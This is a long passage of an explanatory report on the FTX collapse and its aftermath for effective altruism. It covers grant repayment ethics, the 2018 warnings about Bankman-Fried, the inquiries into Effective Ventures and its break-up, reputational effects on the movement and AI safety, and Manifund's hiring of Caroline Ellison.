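Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case on 10 September 2026. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he wants the court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial, and whether what he calls a "crushing fine" is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November. In late October the docket listed no date for the court to decide whether to hear the case, and White had rated his chances as slim. Kaplan refused him a new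 trial in April 2026. He applied for a pardon in June, but the type he requested takes effect after the sentence, so it would restore rights such as voting without releasing him early.

### The case for returning a grant

A grantee could be legally safe and still think it wrong to keep the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2022 that its $1.25 million grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors.

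Supporters of returning grants compared a grantee to someone who accepts a car from a friend and then learns that the friend stole it. The recipient has done nothing wrong so far but ought to give the car back, even if the friend was generous and the car is useful.

FTX had secretly spent $8 billion of its customers' money, so it had nothing left over to give away, whichever account it paid a grant from. This weakens the defence that a particular grant might have come from honest income, though money is hard to trace and FTX did earn real trading fees and raise billions from investors.

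Others, like Yudkowsky, thought of a grant as pay for work, like the wages of FTX's cleaners, which nobody expected them to return. But the cleaners worked for FTX, unlike a researcher studying AI safety. A grant can oblige the recipient to do something and still be a gift, as when a donor gives a university money that it has to spend on a stadium.

Returned grants could repair only a small part of the damage, as some people noted, because all of the Future Fund's giving came to about $140 million, less than 2% of the missing deposits. But that is a poor reason for any one grantee to keep the money, since $10,000 is worth just as much to the customers who receive it whether the total loss is $1 million or $8 billion.

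An effective altruist movement trying to distance itself from Bankman-Fried could hardly defend keeping grants on the grounds that the money would do more good in AI safety than in the accounts of cryptocurrency traders. Perhaps it would have, and for effective altruists this was the most tempting argument, but the same reasoning would have justified taking the deposits in the first place.

### The case against

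Most grantees lacked at least one of ARC's advantages, a mostly unspent grant and other donors ready to replace it.

The car comparison stops working once the money is gone. A charity that spent its grant on salaries in the summer of 2022 has nothing left to return, and repaying would only pass the loss on to its staff or other donors. Lawyers call the underlying idea "change of position". Someone who receives money innocently, and spends it in a way they otherwise wouldn't have, may have a weaker duty to return it. American bankruptcy law gives charities little help of this kind, but the moral principle is sensible. It would be strange to tell a student who had moved cities and spent a grant on a year's rent to borrow $30,000 and send it to the estate.

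The principle protects only money that a grantee had spent or committed by November 2022, and it is weaker for an organisation rich enough to repay without much harm to anyone. Stanford could return its gifts far more easily than Lightcone could. Pollard and Randles reported that Stanford had received about $5.5 million, according to the estate's lawsuit. Lightcone's rejected offer, which covered its unspent FTX money, was close to what this principle would require.

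Some customers had sold their claims at a discount to investment funds, which then collected the payouts. A returned grant might therefore have added to a fund's profit instead of helping a customer recover savings. In 2022 this would have been a reason to look for a way to pay the original customers directly, as one member of Lightcone's staff had hoped to do.

### Whether repayment changes the answer

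In 2022 and for most of 2023, grantees had to assume that customers would lose a lot of money. The estate was still looking for assets, crypto prices were low, and Anthropic had not yet become one of the world's most valuable companies. On that evidence, returned money would help cover customers' real losses. Grantees who gave back unspent money were right to do so, even though asset prices later happened to rise. That luck also doesn't justify anyone who kept unspent money because they thought the customers' losses were not their problem, since they would have kept it even if Anthropic had failed.

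Whether a grantee still owes anything today depends on how the loss is measured. A duty to make good someone's loss normally ends when the victim has been paid, and the accepted claims have now received more than 100%. Little or nothing is therefore left to repay if the loss was the dollar value of the account on 11 November 2022, plus some interest. But if the loss was the bitcoins themselves, customers who held them are still missing most of what they had. The second view seems closer to how the customers themselves saw it. Returning a grant to the estate now would still be a poor way to help them, because the estate divides money by the size of the dollar claim and would not direct it to the people who missed the largest gains.

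The $70 million that non-profits returned also made almost no difference to what creditors received. Without it, a customer who received 105% would still have received more than 104%. The charities made sacrifices to return the money, some of them severe, though nobody could have known in 2022 how little creditors would gain.

Given so much uncertainty, setting the money aside and waiting, as ARC did, was probably the best approach for a grantee who could afford it. This kept the money available for creditors but left $1.25 million idle for more than a year. ARC had said it might change its decision to return the grant if customers and creditors were unexpectedly made whole. It returned the grant anyway in 2024, the same year the court approved a plan to pay customers in full at November 2022 prices.

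## What effective altruism's leaders knew, and the inquiries that followed

Most grantees had no particular reason to distrust Bankman-Fried, but some of effective altruism's leaders had heard complaints about him in 2018, four years before FTX collapsed. About half of Alameda's staff left that year after a dispute over how he ran the firm, and several of them took their concerns to leaders of the movement. Critics and defenders still disagree about what the leaders heard and what they should have done.

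### The 2018 split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched Alameda in autumn 2017. They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes. Nearly all the early staff and much of the funding came from the movement. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, reports that the donor Luke Ding invested $6 million and that Jaan Tallinn lent the firm ether worth $110 million.

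Within months the other managers wanted Bankman-Fried out. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had, while Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers. Early executives also believed he had broken an agreement that would have left him with 40% of the firm. Two people said he had registered himself as its only owner.

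In early April 2018, four executives at Alameda Research called Sam Bankman-Fried to a meeting at the firm's office in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out and said they would quit if he stayed. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused the next day, and the four executives resigned along with about half of the 30 employees.

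People close to the dispute disagree about whether it mainly concerned management or ethics. Some commenters on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) thought the managers left because Bankman-Fried wouldn't tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million, a story they traced to Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*. One of the people behind the buyout offer checked the meeting's agenda and found no mention of this, but wasn't sure that "benign management dispute" was a fair description either. The two kinds of complaint were hard to separate. In another alleged grievance, Bankman-Fried broke a promise to Mac Aulay by leaving a trading program running unattended, which was also bad management.

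### Whom they told, and what MacAskill remembers

Four people with knowledge of the discussions told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in the weeks before the meeting and the months after it. They described Bankman-Fried as dishonest and said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In an email TIME reviewed, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor".

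Bankman-Fried was then on the board of the Centre's American charity. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. TIME heard that MacAskill helped carry out an internal investigation in 2019, which may be the same episode with a different date. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019.

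MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation and they did not want to preempt it. Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill gave his account in his forum post and podcast interviews in April 2024, 13 months after the article.

MacAskill wrote that he heard about the dispute only after it had happened. The people who left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict, and as someone who would double down rather than accept a lower return. They expected Alameda to fail, and MacAskill believed them. When Alameda and FTX became worth billions, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

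Other people's behaviour reassured MacAskill. The investor most involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda and told him there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the Centre's board. In 2022, people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund, worked as regrantors or accepted grants. MacAskill showed a similar draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

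MacAskill's account still doesn't match TIME's. *Personal reflections on FTX* mentions complaints about Bankman-Fried's competence and attitude to risk, whereas TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay had also raised his honesty. In *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast interview with Greenberg, MacAskill said he had heard of only one relationship between Bankman-Fried and a colleague, in mid-2022, and nothing bad about it. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* (2024), a forum post on the gaps in leaders' accounts, points out that MacAskill has not denied hearing ethical complaints. MacAskill was recalling conversations from six years earlier, and TIME relied heavily on anonymous sources, though it also had documents and emails.

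Accounts of a phone call in late 2018 also differ. Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay at the time, told TIME that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill told Greenberg that he remembered the call being about something else. He said he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed the conversation was tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate.

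### Did they know about the fraud?

No evidence has emerged that any of the movement's leaders outside FTX knew that Alameda was taking customers' money. The people who left Alameda in 2018 could not have warned the leaders about this, because FTX did not yet exist. A former employee makes this point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, and TIME reported that none of the people who raised concerns had foreseen the fraud.

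At the trial, Ellison, Wang and FTX's engineering director, Nishad Singh, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the theft of deposits. All three had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, so they had strong reason to name anyone else who knew. Some of Bankman-Fried's harshest early critics also kept money on FTX, which they probably would not have done if they thought he was stealing deposits.

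The closest thing to a warning about a crime was a July 2022 message in a private Slack channel for the movement's leaders. According to the New Yorker, as quoted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, the writer said that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime and called his reputation a major public-relations risk. A member of the channel recalled few replies beyond thanks for the message, and MacAskill has said he does not remember seeing it. The message gave leaders good reason to ask questions, though it mentioned only an unconfirmed investigation, not missing deposits. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone did ask.

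### Did they know he was untrustworthy?

The evidence against them is much stronger here. The planning document, the emails and the trustees' discussion suggest that serious doubts about Bankman-Fried had reached senior people by the end of 2018. Even by MacAskill's account, people he trusted had called Bankman-Fried reckless.

The best defence of effective altruism's leaders is that the critics themselves had changed their minds. In March 2023 one former Alameda employee wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat", because he had predicted that Alameda would blow up and it had made billions. He thought that saying anything harsher in 2022 would have meant ignoring how wrong he had been.

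But Alameda's profits were evidence only against the prediction that it would fail, not against the complaint that Bankman-Fried misled investors, since a dishonest trader can also make money. One commenter on MacAskill's post gave little weight to former critics' decision to work with FTX again, because it brought them closer to a great deal of money. An early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's friendship with MacAskill had discouraged people from speaking out if they wanted jobs in the movement.

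Another commenter estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% chance each year of losing customers' funds, through hacks or bad investments rather than fraud, and lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022. The commenter had told someone about these risks and about FTX's reckless spending, but later found that the person had forgotten most of it. The commenter also kept savings on FTX and lost some of them.

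Meanwhile, MacAskill was recommending Bankman-Fried to others. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter and texted to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" TIME counted about $33 million in Future Fund grants that year to organisations connected with MacAskill. He needed someone less involved to judge the warnings, though the grants don't prove that money made him overlook them.

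### Should they have found out more?

A common reply is that professional investors with far better access to FTX missed the fraud too. Forecasters also missed it. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on any customer funds that year.

MacAskill once asked Singh whether something was wrong, after Michael Lewis told him in September 2022 that Bankman-Fried was trying to raise money from Saudi investors, which MacAskill found odd. Singh said there was no problem with the company. It is unclear how much Singh knew about the fraud when they spoke, but either way, reassurance from an FTX executive was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

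The comparison with investors is weaker than it looks. A commenter on Rebecca Kagan's *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024) argued that an investor loses the same amount whether a company is fraudulent or beaten by a competitor, so fraud is only one risk among many. Fraud is much worse for a charity, because stolen donations bring legal claims and disgrace that an honest bankruptcy would not. The commenter added that FTX's auditors gave no opinion on its internal financial controls in their 2021 reports.

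A crypto donor had already embarrassed the Centre. After American prosecutors charged Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, over weak checks against money laundering, the Centre said it was working on a policy for vetting all its donors. It had hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. By July 2024 the critics still did not know whether the Centre had followed that policy with FTX.

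Nobody seems to have thought it was their job to investigate FTX more deeply. One commenter on *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* thought that no group outside FTX would have taken responsibility for spending $60,000 or more on an investigation. In the commenter's view, Open Philanthropy did not see this as its role and the Centre was taking FTX's money. But if anyone had that responsibility, it was Beckstead, who later ran the foundation and, according to TIME, had heard the warnings in 2018.

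In his 2024 post, MacAskill said he thought pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped far more. FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer. Someone about to help give away $100 million of FTX's money could reasonably have asked about all three. The answers would have been grounds for keeping more distance from Bankman-Fried and praising him less, though they would not have revealed the fraud.

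### The Mintz investigation

Soon after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, a former federal prosecutor, led the team. They reviewed tens of thousands of documents, held dozens of interviews and finished in September 2023. Halperin (2023) wrote that they had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud.

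The finding covers employees, trustees and the leaders of the charities' projects, but not Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy. That December, Effective Ventures published the conclusion but not the details, saying the details could expose things people had said in confidence. Publishing them could also have caused it to lose legal privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers from opponents in court.

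Critics suspected that Mintz had looked only at who knew about the fraud, but Halperin said its task was to investigate the whole relationship. If so, Mintz may have learned a good deal that Effective Ventures has kept private about the earlier warnings. Either way, the public has an answer only to the accusation that leaders knew about the fraud, which had the least evidence behind it.

The investigation also delayed other accounts. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but Mintz feared it would influence other witnesses. He remembers the firm saying it would come close to considering resigning if he published the draft.

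### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British half of Effective Ventures on 19 December 2022. The charity had reported the FTX bankruptcy to the Commission a month earlier. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they handled conflicts of interest, but not who had been warned about Bankman-Fried.

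The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praised the trustees' response to the collapse. The trustees set aside the FTX money the charity still held, £3.3 million and $300,000, and asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection in case it was the proceeds of crime. They also excluded the two trustees with FTX connections from decisions about the bankruptcy. The report does not name these two, but their roles match those of Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill, who advised the Future Fund without pay.

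The inquiry was more critical of the charity's earlier governance. The two trustees' double roles made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or the foundation at any given time. The charity gave trustees no training on conflicts of interest, and it did not require new ones to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, about a month before FTX failed. It had financial rules but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

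Even so, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted that finding in its response. A commenter on *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into* took a "slightly less rosy" view. Both readings are fair, since the charity was badly prepared for the crisis but responded well to it.

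### Who left, and what they said later

Beckstead and MacAskill stayed on as trustees for months but took no part in FTX-related business, which excluded them from much of the board's work. *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* gives this exclusion as the reason Beckstead left both boards on 23 August 2023. MacAskill, a trustee of the British charity since its founding, also resigned before the Commission's inquiry ended. He had planned to stay until new trustees were found, but the search took longer than expected.

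In *A personal statement on FTX*, written soon after the collapse, MacAskill said he had once considered worries about the misuse of effective altruist ideas speculative and had probably been wrong. By 2024 he thought he had been too quick to assume that people in the movement were honest. He also regretted being a trustee of Effective Ventures, an adviser to the Future Fund and effective altruism's best-known advocate at the same time. When FTX failed, his roles as trustee and adviser kept him from speaking freely as an advocate. He wished he had built a larger board and left it as early as 2017 or 2018.

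Kagan, another trustee, resigned in 2023 for the opposite reason to Beckstead's. She thought that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in investigating or reforming. By July 2024 the entire board had changed. Zachary Robinson, who had run the American charity before becoming head of the Centre, presented the new leadership as reform. The critics objected that Kagan had left because she saw too little reform. Habryka said he knew of no staff member who had lost a job over FTX.

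### The argument over a public investigation

Kagan called for an outside investigation with published results. Rob Bensinger, one of the idea's most persistent supporters, wanted to know what had happened to the warnings, who had believed them and why others kept praising Bankman-Fried. He did not assume bad intent, but argued that if people had merely been too trusting, it made little sense to trust them again without checking.

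Some opponents thought the results would be dull. One commenter argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so studying how well they had spread wouldn't teach anyone much. Habryka, however, thought leaders still relied on rumours to protect the movement from bad actors, and that a careful account of how this failed with FTX might persuade them to find something better.

An inquiry also carried legal risks. If someone other than a lawyer ran it, it would probably not be privileged, and its findings could help people who wanted to sue. According to Bensinger, an employee of the Centre also worried that the Charity Commission, whose own inquiry was still open in April 2024, might misread a frank admission and take drastic action against Effective Ventures. That worry was understandable, but it no longer justified silence after the Commission published its report in May.

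Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold interview transcripts than to withhold everything. Bensinger suggested publishing the main events and lessons and leaving out some names and details. This would have protected most witnesses, though readers could probably have guessed the identities of the best-known people.

In October 2024, Robinson wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the organization had made mistakes that hurt the community. He partly blamed the slow communication on chief executives having too many urgent things to do. But nobody appears to have published the kind of investigation Kagan asked for.

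### The break-up of Effective Ventures

In November 2023 the British trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations. Effective Ventures announced the plan in December, together with its settlement with the FTX estate, and expected the work to take one or two years. The FTX affair had shown how much trouble one project's donor could cause the others in the same legal entity.

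Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) gives most of these dates. The first comes from Giving What We Can.

| Project | Its work | Became independent |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Giving pledges | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | AI policy research | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Research on the transition to advanced AI | 28 February 2025 |
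| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Fellowships for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |

80,000 Hours now consists of two British entities, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). The Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds chose to merge and leave Effective Ventures together. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave a target date of 1 July 2025. The two organisations missed it, and were still part of Effective Ventures when the Centre reviewed its year in *Building sustainable momentum*.

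Effective Ventures also sold Wytham Abbey, a manor house it had bought in 2022 for events, for £6 million in November 2025. It had already written £8.6 million off the house's value. The British charity has three trustees and takes on no new projects. It once expected to close in 2025 or later, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity*, but in its latest accounts it expects to close in 2026 or later.

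## The effect on the reputation of effective altruism and AI safety

Few Americans had heard of effective altruism, so few could have held FTX against it. But within weeks of the bankruptcy, more than 30% of the movement's members who answered a survey said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders.

### What the public noticed

*How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works with effective altruist groups. The survey took place in April 2022, seven months before FTX failed. Rethink Priorities' later polls found no dramatic change in public awareness.

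People tend to overstate what they have heard of. In a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1% to 2% could give a rough account, and less than 1% met a stricter standard. In late 2023, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* applied similar checks to a much higher estimate from the polling company YouGov and got 3%, or about 1% on the stricter standard.

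FTX was far better known than effective altruism. In the 2025 survey, 16% of respondents said they had heard of FTX and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried, while about as many said they had heard of MacAskill as of an invented name. If those answers are roughly right, at least seven in eight people who knew of FTX did not know of effective altruism.

Among the few who knew of the movement, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively. On the stricter standard, those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, at 4.4 on average against 5.6. The gap is probably real, but the comparison is based on only about 50 to 110 people (1% to 2% of 5,600), and people who follow financial scandals may dislike effective altruism for other reasons.

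Respondents who had not heard of the movement also read a short description of it, and 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. The description mentioned comparing charities and reducing risks from AI but not Bankman-Fried, so the responses reflect opinions of the ideas rather than the name. They were slightly less favourable than in Rethink Priorities' survey of 4,890 adults in mid-2024, especially among Republicans, older people and people with less education. FTX probably did not cause the drop, because the share of people who had heard of the company fell by three points over the same months.

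### Students

Opinion at universities matters more to effective altruism than opinion among the general public, because the movement recruits at universities. Rethink Priorities interviewed students between November 2022 and February 2023, when FTX was in the news almost daily. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) reports that 13 of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked some organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers brought up FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it so far.

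A commenter on West's post doubted that the interviews could detect the damage. The interviewers had asked what effective altruism meant and where the student first heard of it. Someone who had learned about it in a philosophy class in 2021, and thought much less of it after November 2022, could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. The commenter would have asked directly whether students had any concerns about the movement. The interviews also took place before Bankman-Fried's trial. The results make it unlikely that most students first heard of effective altruism through FTX, but they give little indication of how many students it put off.

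### The movement's members

In a December 2022 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people in the movement how satisfied they were with it on a ten-point scale. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reported the findings the following March. According to West's summary, FTX had reduced satisfaction by between half a point and a full point, to about 7.5.

According to a reply on West's post, satisfaction fell for 43% of the 951 people with ratings from both before and after the collapse, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Most of the declines were one point, but about one in ten were three points or more.

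West concluded that FTX had not changed overall feeling about the movement very much. Several readers made a good case that this understated the change. Someone who would rate the movement 3 out of 10 has usually left and doesn't fill in its surveys, so nearly all the scores fall between about 7 and 9.5, and a drop of up to a point is large within that range. For the same reason, the survey would have missed anyone who had quit in disgust that November.

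Respondents were more negative on the questions about trust. About half said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, its leaders, or the community and its norms. The most involved members were the most worried about the leaders. But most still trusted the organisations, and 47% thought the community had responded well so far, while 21% disagreed.

One commenter blamed the loss of trust more on the months after the fraud, when leaders said little and cited legal reasons, than on the fraud itself. Another didn't want the old kind of trust back, recalling that people had remarked on MacAskill's biceps and deferred to him when they should have questioned him.

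A third had guessed that the effect on satisfaction would be negligible within two years. After one year it had not started to fade. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported average satisfaction of 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. West's figure for that earlier period was higher, at about 7.5, so the decline is more reliable than the exact scores. But by the time of the later survey, members had other reasons to be unhappy. A jury had just convicted Bankman-Fried, and OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

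### Donors and events

The evidence on donors is anecdotal. People who raised money for projects within Effective Ventures told West that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth, a few others had given more to make up for the loss of FTX's money, and most had carried on as before. One organisation found donors more interested. West's best guess was that FTX had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes, apart from the loss of its own money, and had done mild to moderate harm to fundraising for the community itself.

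The fundraisers were describing donors they were still in touch with, so their accounts probably made the situation look better than it was. Another forum member collected more data that October and reported a clear and sizeable deterioration on several measures.

The movement has since partly recovered. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA, describes steady growth until 2022 and several difficult years after that. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "we're on an up right now". He cited attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October 2026, though the story gives no figures for it.

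### What reached AI safety

If West's guess about fundraising was right, losing FTX's money hurt AI safety groups much more than their association with FTX did. The collapse in November 2022 gave donors who were worried about AI no reason to worry less.

None of the surveys separately covered machine-learning researchers, technology workers, academics at leading universities or government staff, the groups whose opinions matter most to AI safety. One commenter on West's post expected these groups to think much worse of effective altruism than its members or the public did, since many of them knew of it without belonging to it. West knew of no plans to survey them. He had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX and found this plausible, but he suspected that effective altruists working in policy overestimated how closely their colleagues followed the movement's troubles.

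He had also heard competing theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers, and wanted data to settle the matter. An AI safety group can protect itself simply by describing its work without mentioning effective altruism. It is hard to tell how many groups did this because of FTX. FTX was part of the reason Lightcone reconsidered its ties to the movement in 2023. Open Philanthropy's 2025 name change is not a clear example, because neither name mentions effective altruism.

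The best-known person to step away from effective altruism is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. AFP considers him a key figure in the movement's early days and reports that he now denies any link to it. He still has personal ties to it through Holden Karnofsky, who announced Open Philanthropy's funding pause in 2022, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. FTX's collapse may be part of why Amodei distanced himself, but by 2026 the head of an AI company had a more immediate reason to do so, because the White House was attacking effective altruism by name.

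The OpenAI board's removal of Altman in November 2023 could also explain any damage. Some current or former board members were reportedly motivated by effective altruist principles, and many people in the industry blamed the movement. The dispute bore more directly on AI safety than the question of whether a rich donor had stolen his money, because it raised the question of whether people worried about AI should have power over the companies building it. Someone at an AI company who turned against effective altruism in the winter of 2023 could have done so because of either FTX or the board dispute, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

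### The disputes of 2026

Effective altruism returned to the news in autumn 2026, mostly because of AI. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an article in The New Republic, traces the movement's feud with the Trump administration to a Department of Defense post calling for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking its concern for animals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argued that organisations tied to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation.

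In these attacks, the administration and its allies objected to warnings about AI and to the rules that might follow. They would presumably have objected even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, but his fraud makes the movement an easier target.

Critics on the left make more use of Bankman-Fried. Gyauch-Lewis brings up FTX in the opening sentence and argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Torres (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, starting from the fact that effective altruism produced Bankman-Fried. Torres accuses the movement's leaders of deliberately spreading a false story that he lived modestly while he lived in a $35 million penthouse, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and concludes that people should worry about the billions its listing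 will bring to the movement.

Critics can fairly cite the penthouse against people who had praised Bankman-Fried's frugality, although repeating a flattering story doesn't prove they knew it was false. The argument from FTX to Anthropic is weaker. A fraud at a crypto exchange is a good reason to check where a movement's money comes from and how its leaders choose their friends, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control, which depends on how the systems behave.

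*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacob Davis, Jacobin, 2026) criticizes effective altruism on grounds unrelated to the FTX fraud. Davis calculates that of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. In his view, much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small, self-selecting community. He adds that safety research often makes AI systems more capable, a complaint many effective altruists share.

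Two weeks earlier Robinson had told AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years. That was true in 2019, when the movement gave global health more than four times as much as AI. According to Davis's figures, this was no longer true of the largest funder by 2025, though it might still be true of the movement as a whole.

Davis is less convincing when he uses Anthropic's stock-market value to argue that AI safety is no longer short of money. Investors were paying for a share of the company's future profits, so its value is a poor measure of spending on safety research. His worry about a community that funds itself deserves more attention. The fraud didn't create that problem, since Rosenfeld had raised much the same one in the spring of 2022, when FTX was still the movement's great success.

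Robinson responds to the criticism by trying to explain the movement's ideas more. He told AFP that they were "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that the attention was a chance to open up. Explaining them is difficult for a movement with no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement had no leader but admitted that sometimes "the story doesn't get told".

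In November 2026 Netflix had an eight-part drama about FTX called *The Altruists*, with Julia Garner as Caroline Ellison (Derschowitz, 2026, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*). An Amazon documentary was on its way (The Ringer, 2026, *The Philosophy of SBF*). People in the crypto industry complained that the Netflix series turned Bankman-Fried's crimes into a love story and shifted blame away from him (Roberts, 2026, *Obamas’ Netflix drama ‘The Altruists’ turns Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud into a love*). The problem for effective altruists is the title. Public memory of FTX had been fading, and the title now links the word "altruists" to the fraud for viewers who had never connected the two. On 5 December Fortune used a picture of Bankman-Fried to illustrate a commentary on effective altruism (Scharpf, 2026, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*), in which Scharpf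 also pointed out that the movement had not invented cost-effective philanthropy.

### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

On 11 September 2026 Manifund, the charity that had copied the Future Fund's regranting model, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda. She had received a two-year sentence for her part in the fraud and was free by January 2026.

Ellison had already been at Manifund for two months, publishing work and helping its users under the name "Carol", when *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed who she was. She started a work trial on 13 July and became a full-time employee on 10 August. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, wrote most of the announcement, and Ellison added a short statement.

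Chen had liked Ellison's blog and invited her to Manifest, a festival, because he wanted to meet her. She came to his booth and asked about joining the team. He said yes partly because he believed in redemption and thought she had earned a chance by admitting her faults, working to repay creditors and serving her sentence. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given his company Manifold early funding and paid for the conference where he met his wife. He had lost out as an FTX customer and wrote that FTX "did wrong", but he still admired much about it.

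His practical reason was that Manifund needed capable people and Ellison understood finance. She had built a tool that checked Manifund's records and found several wrongly registered transactions, worth between tens and hundreds of thousands of dollars. That work was useful, but such large errors in the records of a charity that handles other people's donations are also a reason to give the job to someone donors trust.

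Chen apologised for the pseudonym, calling it a "minor deception", but still thought it had been the right choice because people with famous names often work under different ones. Ellison said she had not wanted a public announcement when she might lose the job a month later. She wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why some people would not want to work with her.

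The objections came within hours. Cate Hall commented that the decision showed terrible judgement and would hurt other effective altruist organisations as well as Manifund. Another commenter, Electrace, pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal. Electrace thought finding bad transactions was the least one could expect from anyone in such a job, and asked whether Chen had advertised the position or considered anyone else. Piancey thought the decision looked worse because Manifund was still fighting the FTX estate's lawsuit.

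The most consequential reply came from Robinson, who had seen some of the damage from FTX first-hand at Effective Ventures. He said he believed in second chances, and had briefly managed a grants programme for criminal justice reform. But he argued that trust "has to be earned, not simply extended", and that going from prison for financial crimes to a role influencing charitable money within months was too fast. He said the Centre would not hire someone recently convicted of financial fraud for a finance job, whatever the effect on its reputation. He also objected that Chen and Ellison had made a decision alone when other organisations would bear some of the harm.

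The Centre has no authority over Manifund and could only withdraw its own help. Robinson announced that, for the foreseeable future, the Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its events.

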